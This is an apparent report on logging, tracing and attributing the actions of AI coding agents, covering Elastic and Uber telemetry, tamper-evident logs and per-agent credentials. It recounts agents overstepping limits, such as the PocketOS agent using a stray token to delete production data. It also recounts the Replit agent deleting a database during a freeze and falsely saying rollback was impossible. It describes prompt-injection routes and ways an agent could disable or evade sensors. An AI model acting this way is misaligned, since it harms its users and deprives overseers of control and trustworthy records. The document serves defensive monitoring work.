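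Elastic, which sells a platform for storing and searching logs, built a collector for its own staff, a script of about 280 lines that uses Cursor's hooks. When Cursor waits for approval of an action, the script returns "allow" before writing its log entry, so a logging fault can't hold up the developer. Elastic's existing software then sends the log to a central database. In the two months after the May 2026 rollout, the company collected over 13 million tool-call events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users.

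Elastic published this sample record of a command that an agent was about to run:

| Field | Value in the sample | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 2 June 2026, 09:14:31 UTC | When the hook fired |
| `user`, `email`, `host` | `adeveloper`, an email address, `macbook-dev42` | The person's account and the machine |
| `agent`, `ide` | `cursor`, `cursor-cli` | The agent program, here started from the command line and not from the editor |
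| `model` | `some-model-id` | The model in use |
| `session_id` | `f3b9...` | The session, which links this record to the others from the same run |
| `hook_event_name` | `beforeShellExecution` | The point at which the hook fired |
| `tool_name`, `command` | `Shell`, `npm test -- --watch=false` | The tool and the exact command, here one that runs a project's tests |
| `file_path`, `mcp_server` | Empty | The file or the external tool server, for calls that involve one |
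| `final_status`, `duration`, `duration_ms` | Empty | The result and the time taken, which don't exist before the command runs |
| `event` | Category `process`, type `start`, no outcome | The same event in Elastic's common vocabulary, so that analysts can search it alongside other security logs |
| `raw` | Shortened in the sample | The original data from Cursor |

The record shows that an agent, not a person, issued the command. It doesn't contain the user's instruction or the model's reasoning, and Elastic concedes that a prompt-injected agent would be visible in these logs only through its actions.

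Even so, the logs let Elastic answer questions that it previously couldn't. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which surprised the company. Staff were using more than 300 different servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools and data, and 86 per cent of those servers had only one or two users each. Analysts can also use the logs to learn how often a machine normally reads files that hold credentials. Elastic suggests that if the norm is about four reads a day, 20 in an hour outside the current project are worth investigating. These findings are about usage, however, and Elastic doesn't report catching an agent that misbehaved.

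### Uber's findings

Uber's system reads the records that agent programs already leave on disk. Li and colleagues describe a sensor that runs every hour on company MacBooks and searches the local databases of three coding agents, Cursor, Claude Code and Cline. From these it rebuilds each session, including the user's prompts, the agent's stored reasoning, MCP tool calls and their results, and the tools and packages installed on the machine. Each run takes 0.182 seconds on average.

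Detection happens in two steps because it would cost too much to examine every session closely. A cheap language model discards sessions that are clearly harmless, and a more capable model investigates the rest. The second model can read a tool's source code, look up known attack methods and check company policy. If a user asks for a summary of a ticket and the agent reads the keys for logging in to other machines, the investigating model can see both the request and the agent's departure from it.

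Over more than ten months, the system reached over 7,200 machines and grew to process over 10,000 sessions a day. It found hundreds of credentials, in 26 categories, that had inadvertently left Uber's network. Analysts who reviewed its alerts judged 34 per cent of them to be real problems and another 17 per cent to be correct but harmless, mostly triggered by the company's penetration testers. The remaining 49 per cent were false alarms, largely from long sessions on big codebases.

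In Uber's tests on 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, the system caught 28 attacks and raised no false alarms. It caught only one of the five attacks that abused an agent's permissions, the category closest to the PocketOS deletion. The test result measures something different from the 49 per cent, which is a share of alerts, not of all sessions. Li and colleagues explain that many of these alerts were cautious referrals of complicated but innocent work. Still, a company that installs such a system should expect about half of its analysts' reviews to turn out to be false alarms.

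With hourly collection, a credential had often left the company by the time an alert appeared, and there were too many alerts to review by hand. Uber therefore added a hook that scans each prompt before it leaves the machine. The hook looks for text that matches the known format of a password or key, or that looks random enough to be one. Of the 212 unique credentials it flagged, 206 were genuine, a precision of 97.2 per cent. That figure doesn't measure how many credentials the hook missed. Li and colleagues add that simple pattern matching fails against attacks that can be detected only by understanding what a tool does.

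Uber doesn't present the system as a product for sale, and it has released the sensor and the detection code. But Uber reported the figures itself, and they mostly concern leaked secrets. The multi-stage attacks that the paper describes in detail were exercises Uber ran.

### Traces in a shared format

Uber's sensor has to interpret each agent program's private files, which can change with any update. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for records of running software, offers a common format. Its basic unit is the *span*, one piece of work with a start, an end and labelled attributes. A *trace* is a tree of spans.

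OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each call to a model and recommend naming it after the operation and the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend these names to agents. Honeycomb, which sells software for examining traces, lists `invoke_agent` for a run of an agent and `execute_tool` for a tool call. A trace of the session with the failing test might begin like this:

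```
invoke_agent coding-agent
    chat model-name
    execute_tool shell
    chat model-name
```

The spans can also carry identifiers for the agent and the conversation, according to the documentation of Axiom, another seller of such software. An investigator could use the conversation identifier to gather everything from one session.

The products differ widely in the records they produce. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* compares the records from Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Cowork on an identical task. Kovrr sells governance software that combines such records with others, so it has an interest in finding them insufficient on their own. Four of the five agents recorded the shell command and its output, but the share of attributes that used the standard names for generative AI ranged from 5 to 100 per cent. A detection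 rule that looks for the standard name for a token count would find nothing in the records of an agent that uses a different name, and no error would warn the analyst.

The standard names aren't stable either. Kovrr counted 188 stability labels in the definitions for generative AI, all of which read "development". Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of five successive versions, including a new name for the attribute that identifies the model's provider. Kovrr also found no standard attribute for recording a person's approval. Four of the agents recorded approvals under non-standard names, so a company that kept only the standard attributes would discard those records.

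These are real problems, but mostly engineering ones. A company can translate the formats, pin its rules to one version and test them after each update. When Elastic had a similar problem with the varying data from Cursor's hooks, it copied the fields it needed into fixed positions and kept the original data as a backup.

### Secrets and personal data in the logs

Microsoft, which sells tools for this kind of monitoring, recommends logging prompts, responses, retrieved content, tool arguments and the permissions in force. In its example, a research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes the content to an email agent, which forwards confidential documents to outsiders. A monitor for errors and delays shows nothing unusual because no program fails, so the evidence has to come from the content that passed between the agents.

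Content like this can include passwords, customers' data and a detailed account of how each employee works. Uber removes secrets by automated scanning where it can, encrypts the data and gives access only to security staff. Elastic chose to collect less. It says its script logs command lines and file paths but no file contents, prompts or model responses, and before the rollout it published what the script collects. The `raw` field is worth checking before adapting the script, however, because storing the hook's data whole would also store file contents. Anthropic's sample data for a tool call that writes a file include the text to be written.

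Vendors' assurances also need checking. According to its documentation, GitHub Copilot CLI would turn off its telemetry rather than send it over an unencrypted connection. In Kovrr's test, it sent 407 kilobytes, including prompts, over an unencrypted connection without a warning.

Elastic's approach is easier to defend to staff and works for an inventory or a search for suspicious commands, but it wouldn't have captured the hidden instruction in Microsoft's example. A company that wants to investigate prompt injections has to keep some content, at least for a while, and restrict who can read it.

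### When a sensor goes quiet

These recorders all run inside the agent program, so content that subverts the agent can subvert them too. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for more secure agent credentials, lists this weakness among the causes of past incidents, in which safeguards ran inside the process they were supposed to constrain. Kovrr found that all five agents it tested read their telemetry settings from a file in the user's home folder or from an environment variable. A coding agent can often change both.

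Elastic acknowledges the same weakness in its collector. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and on a Mac the log file's owner can write to it until the central system has copied it. An agent running under that developer's account would probably have the same access. If the hook crashes, Cursor continues without it by default. The hooks that Elastic distributes through its company account also don't apply to a developer who logs in to Cursor with a personal account.

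Sensors can also fail by accident. Elastic found that Cursor silently failed to run a hook script if the script's path contained a space. Cursor also reads its hook settings only at startup, so the deployment tools reported success on every machine, but no data arrived until staff restarted Cursor.

Claude Code and GitHub Copilot both let administrators impose telemetry settings that users can't override, according to Kovrr, which took this from the vendors' documentation and didn't test it. On Linux, Elastic's hook command compares the installed script with a known fingerprint each time it runs, and replaces the script if it is missing or out of date. Cursor can also be set to block an action when a hook fails. This is a serious drawback for a sensor, because a bug in the logging would then stop developers from working.

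It also helps to raise an alert when a machine stops sending agent events while it is plainly still in use. Elastic recommends comparing the event stream with a separate inventory of where agents are installed. Some systems use a *heartbeat*, a regular message from the sensor to confirm that it is running. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), a design for managing deployed agents, points out that a heartbeat shows only that the software reported recently. An agent that suppresses one record but keeps the heartbeat going would pass this check.

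No agent in Kovrr's six sessions was trying to hide. Kovrr notes that the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 joined the company's internal network with a setting that turned logging off, and kept its working state in memory instead of on disk. Hiding is therefore a practical problem, and it matters most for the agents that a company would most want to record. Host telemetry is less vulnerable to it, as long as the agent lacks the administrator rights needed to disable the sensor.

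### A gateway between the agent and its tools

A *gateway* is a server that forwards calls between the agent and its tools or its model. It runs outside the agent program, so the agent can't edit its log, and it can refuse a call. In *AZOWL AgentOps*, for example, a central endpoint for tools checks the identity of the software running the agent, its role, its permission for that tool and its current task.

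Uber considered a gateway and decided against relying on one for detection. Li and colleagues found that it would require changes to the agent programs, didn't work with streamed responses, and captured only part of the context. The gateway would receive the prompt and reasoning behind a tool call only if the agent program sent them.

A gateway also records only the traffic that passes through it. In the invented case, the agent's shell started a script that called the cloud service directly, so a gateway for MCP tools would have recorded nothing. To capture such calls, the company would need to block all other routes to the cloud service, so that even a child process had to use the gateway. That is feasible for a server with one narrow job, but much harder on a developer's laptop, where ordinary work involves connecting to many places.

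### Logs that reveal tampering

Once a record exists, the company has to stop anyone from changing it unnoticed. *Append-only* storage lets new entries be added but prevents changes to old ones. A *hash chain* makes changes detectable, though still possible, using a hash function such as SHA-256. The function turns any data into a short fingerprint, which changes if the data is altered even slightly.

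*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, uses such a chain. Each row has a sequence number *n*, some content *r(n)* and a hash that also covers the hash of the row before:

*h(n) = SHA-256(h(n−1), n, r(n))*

Suppose row 57 records a deletion and someone changes it to a read. The row's content no longer matches its hash. If the person recalculates that hash, row 58 no longer matches, because it contains row 57's old hash. A program that recomputes the chain from the start will find the break.

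An intruder with full control of the database could recalculate every row from 57 onwards, or cut off the end of the log, and the remaining chain would still pass the test. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets the operator copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. The choice of storage matters if a customer or a court will read the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes publishing such hashes on a blockchain, points out that readers of an append-only log still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the log.

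*aiAuthZ* reconciles permanent records with the duty to delete personal data. Its chain covers fingerprints of the content, not the encrypted content, so the operator can erase the content after the retention period and the chain can still be verified. The records continue to show that each decision was made and what its outcome was.

None of this protects against an event that never reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that stronger cryptography can't solve this problem. For example, an agent might send two approved emails and log both, or it might also send a third, unapproved email and leave it out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, and every signature and hash would verify. An auditor who has only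 the agent's log can't tell which happened, and so can't confirm that a person approved every email.

The missing evidence has to come from a record that the agent and its operators don't write. According to Zhao, the paper *Hearsay* tested this on 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the agent program's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result fits the argument.

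Zhao's worked example uses a mail gateway as the outside record. The agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails with attachments, while the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The company now knows that its agent log may be incomplete. It can't conclude that the agent sent the fourth email, because people can also use that account.

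## The case for giving each agent its own identity and credentials

An account belonging only to the agent would have nearly settled who sent the fourth email in Zhao's example. Many services that an agent can damage already keep an audit log that the agent usually can't edit, so the only change needed is for each entry to carry a name that belongs to one agent.

The strongest version of this proposal gives a separate credential to every instance (running copy) of an agent. Each credential covers only the current task and expires within minutes or hours. If a storage volume disappears, the company can check the audit log to see which instance deleted it. It can then revoke that instance's credential without disrupting anything else, whereas revoking the ops-bot token would stop every program that relies on ops-bot.

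Narrow credentials also prevent some harm. An agent whose only token lacks permission to delete volumes can't delete one, whether it has made a mistake, followed an injected instruction or obeyed an intruder. A monitor, by contrast, has to recognise a deletion as suspicious, and may do so too late.

*Back to the Future*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. According to the post, people commonly give agents their personal and work logins instead, which repeats the old problem of password sharing.

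### How a user's authority reaches a sub-agent

Most designs build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. The program receives an *access token*, whose *scope* lists what the program may do. *Token exchange*, an extension from 2020, lets a program trade one token for another with a different holder or narrower permissions.

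Suppose the company in the invented case has replaced the ops-bot token with this system. The developer asks the coding agent to fix the test and clear out old test data. The agent starts a sub-agent to handle the clean-up.

1. The developer logs in to the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, and approves access to test storage. The agent program receives a token that names the developer.
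2. The agent program also has to establish which program it is. A *workload identity* system, such as the open standard SPIFFE, gives it a short-lived credential after checking where and how it is running.
3. The agent program sends both to the authorisation server, with the service it wants to use and the scope it needs. The server checks company policy and returns a token that names the developer as the subject and the agent as the actor.
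4. The sub-agent repeats the exchange, using the coding agent's token and a credential of its own. The server should grant it no more than the coding agent had. The standard leaves this to the server's policy.
5. The sub-agent presents its token to the storage service. The service checks the signature, expiry time, intended recipient and scope, then carries out the request and writes an entry in its audit log.

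In simplified form, the sub-agent's token might contain:

```
subject:    developer@example.com
actor:      cleanup-agent-02
              previous actor: coding-agent-481
recipient:  storage-service
scope:      read and delete volumes, test storage only
expires:    14:40 UTC
```

This sub-agent acts *on behalf of* the developer, and the token identifies them both. If the agent program leaves out its own credential in the third step, the server may issue a token that identifies only the developer. The agent then acts *as* the developer, and the service can't tell them apart. Coding agents often act as the developer even without a token exchange, because they run under the developer's account and use the logins stored there. NIST objects that this undermines *non-repudiation*, the ability to show who took an action even if that party denies it.

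Expiry limits how long a mistake or theft can last. Many services check a token's signature without asking the issuer whether the token has been revoked, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires. That is tolerable if it expires within ten minutes, but not if it lasts a year. However, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a token can outlive its task, or expire partway through and force the agent to request another.

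### One deletion under three kinds of credential

Now suppose that the company set the scope too broadly, and the clean-up deletes a volume it needed. These invented log entries describe the same deletion under a shared service account, the developer's own login and a delegated token:

```
14:32:07 volume.delete vol-31 success
  actor_type=service_user actor=ops-bot

14:32:07 volume.delete vol-31 success
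  actor_type=user actor=developer@example.com

14:32:07 volume.delete vol-31 success
  actor_type=oauth_grant actor=cleanup-agent-02
  via=coding-agent-481 on_behalf_of=developer@example.com
  token_id=tk-9f3
```

The three actor types come from *Audit Logs*, part of the cloud computing company Modal's documentation, which also lists volume deletion as an action customers can search for. The fields for the chain of agents, the user and the token are additions. A service could receive all this information in a token and still record only the developer's name, so a company should check what its services record before relying on their logs.

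To trace the first entry, an investigator has to list every person and program that could have used the ops-bot token, then search their machines. The second entry is worse in one respect, because it looks like evidence against the developer. Host telemetry might clear the developer by linking the request to the agent's process, but only if the company collected it.

The investigator can identify one sub-agent and its parent directly from the third entry. But the name "coding-agent-481" is useful only if the company has a record of which session had it. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping the record of an agent's identity after the agent is retired, so that revoking a credential doesn't erase the evidence of whose it was.

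### Where the proposals stand

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for the OpenID Foundation, the body responsible for a widely used login standard. Surapani and colleagues credit South's group with arguing that delegation to agents should be authenticated, authorised and auditable. On this view, software should also translate the permissions a user gives in ordinary language into access settings that a person can review.

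NIST's work on agent identity is at an early stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which outlines a possible project on applying existing identity standards to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the center used the draft to ask industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision.

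*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme note for a conference talk, put the number of formal responses at over 600. In mid-November 2026, NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave the status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the draft had "AI".) NIST had published a summary of the responses but not yet a draft description of the project. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

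Companies can already use OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE to issue short-lived, narrow tokens that work with only one service, according to NIST's blog post. Among newer specifications, Rich Authorization Requests allow a token to specify details of a transaction, and Transaction Tokens would carry the original authorisation through a chain of people and agents.

The survey by Surapani and colleagues draws on 89 works, from about 180 that they screened. It concludes that no type of credential is enough alone, for reasons that a comparison makes fairly clear:

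| Credential | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The caller has the key | The task, the person behind it, any time limit and the chain of agents |
| OpenID Connect login | Which person logged in | Whether that person authorised the action |
| Delegated OAuth token | Permission for certain actions on a service | Whether the action fits the user's actual request |
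| Proof-of-possession token | The caller also has a matching secret key | Whether the action fits the user's actual request |
| Workload identity | Which running program is calling | The user it is working for |

A good system would therefore combine several of them. The survey finds that agent services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft can authenticate an agent and restrict the kinds of tools it uses, but the service at the end of the chain receives the agent's identity without the scope that a person delegated to it. More ambitious designs have each agent sign its part of the chain. Surapani and colleagues describe the agreement among such proposals as a shared intuition in a few early sources, not a settled consensus, which seems fair given that hardly anyone has deployed them.

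### The token that PocketOS's agent found

In the PocketOS deletion, an agent used a credential that nobody had given it. The founder's post and the cloud host's reply agree on the main facts. Crane, the founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent went looking for a token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms for Railway, the cloud host, that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it. Both posts print the same command. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), includes no reply from either.

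Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane wrote that they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root". Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one for a single project that can be limited to one environment, and says PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. He concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

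Crane seems to be wrong about environments but may be right about operations. The three tokens that Abdelwahab describes for customers' own use work in different places but allow the same operations. If the web domains that PocketOS's token was meant for belonged to live services, even a properly chosen project token would have needed access to the production environment and might still have been able to delete the production volume. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, but Abdelwahab mentions such narrow permissions only for outside applications that connect through OAuth.

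Abdelwahab also disputes Crane's belief that the backups were deleted along with the volume. He says the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the company keeps separate copies off-site. Railway's chief executive told ABC News his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane.

Neither post includes the audit log entry for the deletion, so its contents must partly be inferred. Railway had audit logs before the incident, and the announcement in its *Feedback* thread on the feature promised a record of which user made each change. As of November 2026, Railway's *Audit Logs* documentation lists the event type, time, project, environment and actor. The actor can be a user, Railway's staff or Railway's own system, with no category for an agent or a token. If the log worked the same way in April, it probably attributed the deletion to the token's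 owner, who would be Crane.

The request contained little other identifying information. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's interface treated it like a command from a person or an automated build. Railway's records could show that somebody used a valid token to delete a particular volume at a particular time, but not that the token came from an unrelated file or that its owner had created it for web domains. The evidence that an agent made the request came from the Cursor session, which Crane had at PocketOS. Without that session, the deletion would have looked much like the work of an insider or someone using a stolen token.

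Log retention could also have been a problem. Railway keeps audit logs for 30 days on its Pro plan and 18 months for large customers, but only 48 hours on its cheaper plans. A small company on one of these plans that didn't notice a deletion until after a long weekend might find no record of it.

Railway now delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for those made on its website. Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk and lets the user choose which projects to share. An agent connected this way could still find an old token in a file and call the API directly, as this one did, so he goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

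### Keys that the scheme doesn't cover

The same objection applies to agent identities in general. Giving the PocketOS agent its own narrow credential would have achieved nothing while it could still reach a more powerful one. NIST warns that even agents with strictly limited permissions may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. A company therefore has to find and remove its old keys as well as issue new ones. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts the ratio of machine to human identities in companies at more than 80 to 1, counting service accounts and tokens as well as agents. Some of those keys will be like the one at PocketOS, whose owner didn't know what it could do.

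Proof-of-possession tokens help against simple copying. The caller must prove it also holds a secret key, so a token left in a file is useless by itself. But an agent that runs under the developer's account may be able to use the key too. NIST suggests running local agents in a tightly controlled container. If the company sets it up carefully, this would keep both the token and the key out of the agent's reach, but it would also remove some of the access that makes a coding agent convenient.

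Some older services accept only a static key. One workaround is a gateway that holds the key, accepts delegated tokens from agents and calls the service for them. The agent never handles the key, and the gateway's log records which agent made each request. The service's own log still shows only the shared key, so an investigator has to match the two logs by time and resource, which is awkward when several agents are active at once.

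A simpler option is to create a separate, named key for each agent. Webflow, which makes website-building software, logs an API token as an actor and records the token's name if it has one, according to its *Event types* documentation. Such an entry could identify the agent, but not the session or the person who started it. Separate keys are probably the best first step for a small company, because they need no authorisation server and let the company revoke one agent's access at a time.

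### What delegation chains lose

Surapani and colleagues describe how information is lost as agents pass work along. The first agent summarises the user's request, a sub-agent gets only part of the summary, and the sub-agent then calls a service with a credential that identifies the program but not the user. They use the term *attribution gap* for valid calls that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider such calls more dangerous than calls without a credential, because every formal check passes.

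The gap appears to be common. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The exact figure deserves some caution, because Strata sells identity software and Surapani and colleagues qualify the result with "if representative".

Token exchange can preserve the names in a chain, as in the sub-agent's token above. However, under the standard, services aren't supposed to consider earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. Signatures at every step would make the chain harder to forge, but only if every program in it takes part. When a chain crosses into another company, the two companies also have to agree on how much of it to reveal. A signed chain records who passed authority to whom, but it doesn't show whether the sub-agent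 received an accurate description of the job.

### A valid identity and an unexplained action

Even a complete record of the users and agents involved in an action doesn't explain why it happened. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential. Security researchers call this a *confused deputy*, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for them.

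With perfect identities, the payment service's log would correctly name the user and both agents, but it would look the same whether or not the user had asked for the payment. Similarly, according to guidance summarised by Enterprise Security Tech, compromised agents with excessive permissions can approve payments or change contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs.

Narrower scopes would have stopped this payment, which is a good reason to use them. But ordinary scopes are coarse. As the survey notes, `email.send` lets an agent send email but doesn't restrict the recipient or the task. Rich Authorization Requests can add such details if somebody knows them in advance, but people use agents partly to avoid working them out. Asking the user to approve each new step has the weakness already seen with Codex, and NIST warns against relying on it too heavily. Some harmful actions will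 therefore fall within an agent's permissions. To explain those actions, an investigator has to find out what the agent had read before it acted.

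## Reconstructing what an agent did and why

To find out what an agent had read before it acted, an investigator first has to show which session the action came from. In the invented case, no single record shows this. The provider's record ends with a request to run `cleanup.sh`, and the cloud service's audit log shows only a deletion by "ops-bot". The investigator has to connect the two through the records in between, using *join keys*, which are values that appear in two records and show that the records belong together.

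### The ops-bot deletion, step by step

Suppose the company's hook records every tool call along with the agent program's process number, and every laptop has endpoint software. Two engineers in the same office also use the ops-bot account, and so does a scheduled job on a server elsewhere. The records show four events:

| Time | Event | Where it appears | What joins it to the previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
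| 10:02:11.3 | The model requests `cleanup.sh` | Provider-side telemetry and the hook's record | (The two records share a tool-call identifier) |
| 10:02:11.9 | A shell starts as process 7314 | Host telemetry | The shell's parent has the process number in the hook's record, and the command text matches |
| 10:02:12.4 | Process 7316 reads the token file | Host telemetry | The parent of process 7316 is process 7314 |
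| 10:02:13.0 | "ops-bot" deletes the volume | Cloud audit log | The credential and network address fit, but only the time points to process 7316 |

The links from the request to the token file are strong because each tool-call identifier belongs to one call and the operating system records which process started which. The investigator should still check the start times, because operating systems reuse process numbers and an agent program can run several commands at once.

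The link from the token file to the deletion is much weaker. The credential narrows the source to the agent's script, the two engineers and the scheduled job. The network address rules out the job, which runs on a server with a different address. But every machine in this office reaches the internet through one shared address, so the deletion could have come from the script or either engineer. Only the gap of 0.6 seconds points to the script in particular.

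Such a short gap is good evidence if the clocks agree. If the laptop's clock ran one second slow, the script actually read the token at 10:02:13.4, after the deletion, and can't have caused it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent clocks among the technical difficulties of reporting agent incidents. The investigator should compare the two clocks, then check whether either engineer's laptop was connected to the cloud service at that moment. If neither was, the script is the only known candidate left. This reasoning fails if somebody has a copy of the token on a machine the company doesn't know about.

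If the cloud service returned a request number with each reply, the script could have printed it, and the matching number in the audit log would have linked the two records more reliably. A delegated token issued for that session would also have worked. When the credential is shared and there is no such number, an investigator can honestly report only a set of possible actors, according to Kovrr's *Closing the Gap* (2026).

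### What remains without the hook's record

If the hook's record is missing but the provider still has the session, the investigator can match the request to the shell by the command text and the time. The next model request also contains the line "clean-up finished", which suggests that the script ran to the end. That would usually be enough, but if the developer had two sessions open in the same project and both ran the script, the records might not show which one caused the deletion.

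If the provider's copy is gone too, the host telemetry still proves that a process started by the agent program ran the script and read the token file, and the audit log still proves that somebody used ops-bot to delete the volume. These two records don't prove that the model requested the script, because the developer could have typed the command in the editor's own terminal. The conversation file on the laptop may supply that proof, if nobody has altered it.

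A process that runs under the agent program may not come from a request by the model, even when nobody typed anything. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney's *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* describes a malicious skill (an add-on with instructions for an agent) for Claude Code. Researchers at their company, Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reproduced the attack in a controlled test. The skill's commands ran while the agent program was still preparing the prompt, and sent the developer's GitHub token to the attacker. When the model received the prompt, it refused to run the skill, but the token had already been sent. An investigator who had only the model's inputs and outputs would probably conclude that the attack had failed.

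Connecting a session to a person requires another join key, and agent programs supply different ones. In Kovrr's test, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and one of Codex's record streams included the user's company email address. GitHub Copilot CLI gave only a scrambled pseudonym, and Gemini CLI gave the computer's name and the local username. A company can build a table that matches these identifiers to its staff, but should do so before an incident. It should also keep its records for similar periods. If it keeps agent logs for six months and cloud logs for 90 days, it can join them only for the last 90 days.

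### When request and action come apart

A model may request a command that never runs, because the sandbox blocks it or the developer refuses it. A hook that runs before the command still records the attempt, so a count of requested deletions can exceed the number of actual deletions. The opposite error happens when the connection drops after the cloud service has received a request to delete a volume. The script then reports a failure even though the volume is gone. The cloud service's audit log should show what happened in both cases.

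When a child process carries out the action, the investigator needs the contents of `cleanup.sh` as they were at 10:02, which may differ from the file on the laptop a week later. The project's version history will contain that version only if somebody saved it there. Otherwise the company needs a fingerprint or a copy from the time of the run.

If the agent wrote a scheduled job that ran later, the job's parent process is the operating system's scheduler, so investigators can't use process numbers to trace the job to the agent. They have to use the job's file instead, because host telemetry may show the agent's process writing the file and the scheduler later starting it. In the elimination above, a network address pointing to the server with the scheduled job wouldn't have cleared the agent, because the agent might have written the job weeks earlier.

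When a main agent delegates a task to a sub-agent, its own record may contain only the tool call that started the sub-agent and the summary that came back, while the deletion is recorded in the sub-agent's session. The investigator can join the two sessions only if the sub-agent's record includes the main agent's session or tool-call identifier. The investigator also needs the message the main agent sent to delegate the task. If the developer asked to clear test data and the main agent shortened this to "clear old data", the main agent introduced the error, even though the sub-agent made the deletion.

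### Evidence for each cause

Suppose the investigator has shown that the model requested the script and that the script deleted the volume. All four causes are still possible, and each requires different evidence.

| Cause | Evidence that would distinguish it | Evidence that would only suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choice | Everything the model had read, with nothing that called for the script; repeated runs from the same point in which the model requests it again | The model's later explanation; the absence of a security alert |
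| Prompt injection | An outsider's text in the model's input, before the tool call, that calls for this action; repeated runs in which the request disappears when the text does | A suspicious page the agent might have opened; an injection alert elsewhere in the session |
| A malicious or stolen account | A user message ordering the deletion, with login records that show who sent it | An unusual hour or network address; the developer's name in the audit log |
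| Permissions or set-up | The script's target and the token's permissions at the time, with a test showing that a person running the same command gets the same result | The success of the deletion; a later change to the permissions |

The session alone may not be enough to distinguish an injection from an honest mistake. Suppose the model read a note in the project folder with an instruction to run `cleanup.sh` before the tests. A colleague could have written this bad instruction as ordinary documentation, or an intruder could have added it as an injection. The model read the same words in either case, so the investigator has to check the project's version history to find out who wrote them.

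Repeated runs can test whether the note made a difference. The investigator would restore the session to the point just before the tool call, in an isolated copy of the system, and run it 20 times with the note and 20 times without. If the model requests the script in 18 of the runs with the note and none of the runs without it, the note very probably caused the request. This test needs the same model version and all the original tool outputs, which a company may no longer have. Researchers already use related methods to study failed tasks. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions two, REFLECT and CausalFlow, which replay a run with a correction or change individual steps.

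The original text can be hard to recover. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that manipulated text may exist only briefly before or during a run, and they want the full context stored in tamper-proof form. The text may also have arrived in an earlier session. Li and colleagues describe poisoned notes and stored history that keep unsafe instructions active over many turns, so a search limited to the session with the deletion could miss the source. They add that attackers can distort the evidence in logs by inserting their own text.

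If someone used the developer's account to send a message ordering the deletion, overeagerness would be an unlikely explanation, but the investigator would still need login records to establish who typed it, such as which device the person used and whether they passed a second security check. The developer also may not have issued every command that ran under their account. Datadog's researchers found that settings files inside a project could make coding agents run the project's code before the developer had sent any prompt. Levine and colleagues point out that if that code used the developer's credentials, other services could record its actions as the developer's.

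A fault in the set-up is the easiest of the four to establish without the session, because the company can usually inspect the script and the token itself. Investigators may therefore favour it, but they still need the session to explain the attempt.

### What the Replit agent wrote about itself

A company without good records may resort to asking the agent what happened. Jason Lemkin did this in July 2025 after an agent from Replit, a software-building platform, deleted a live database. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, and was building an app for it. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes.

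The agent's answers varied in quality. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent admitted to running commands without authorisation and to panicking when database queries came back empty. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. In posts reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), Lemkin wrote that Replit had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

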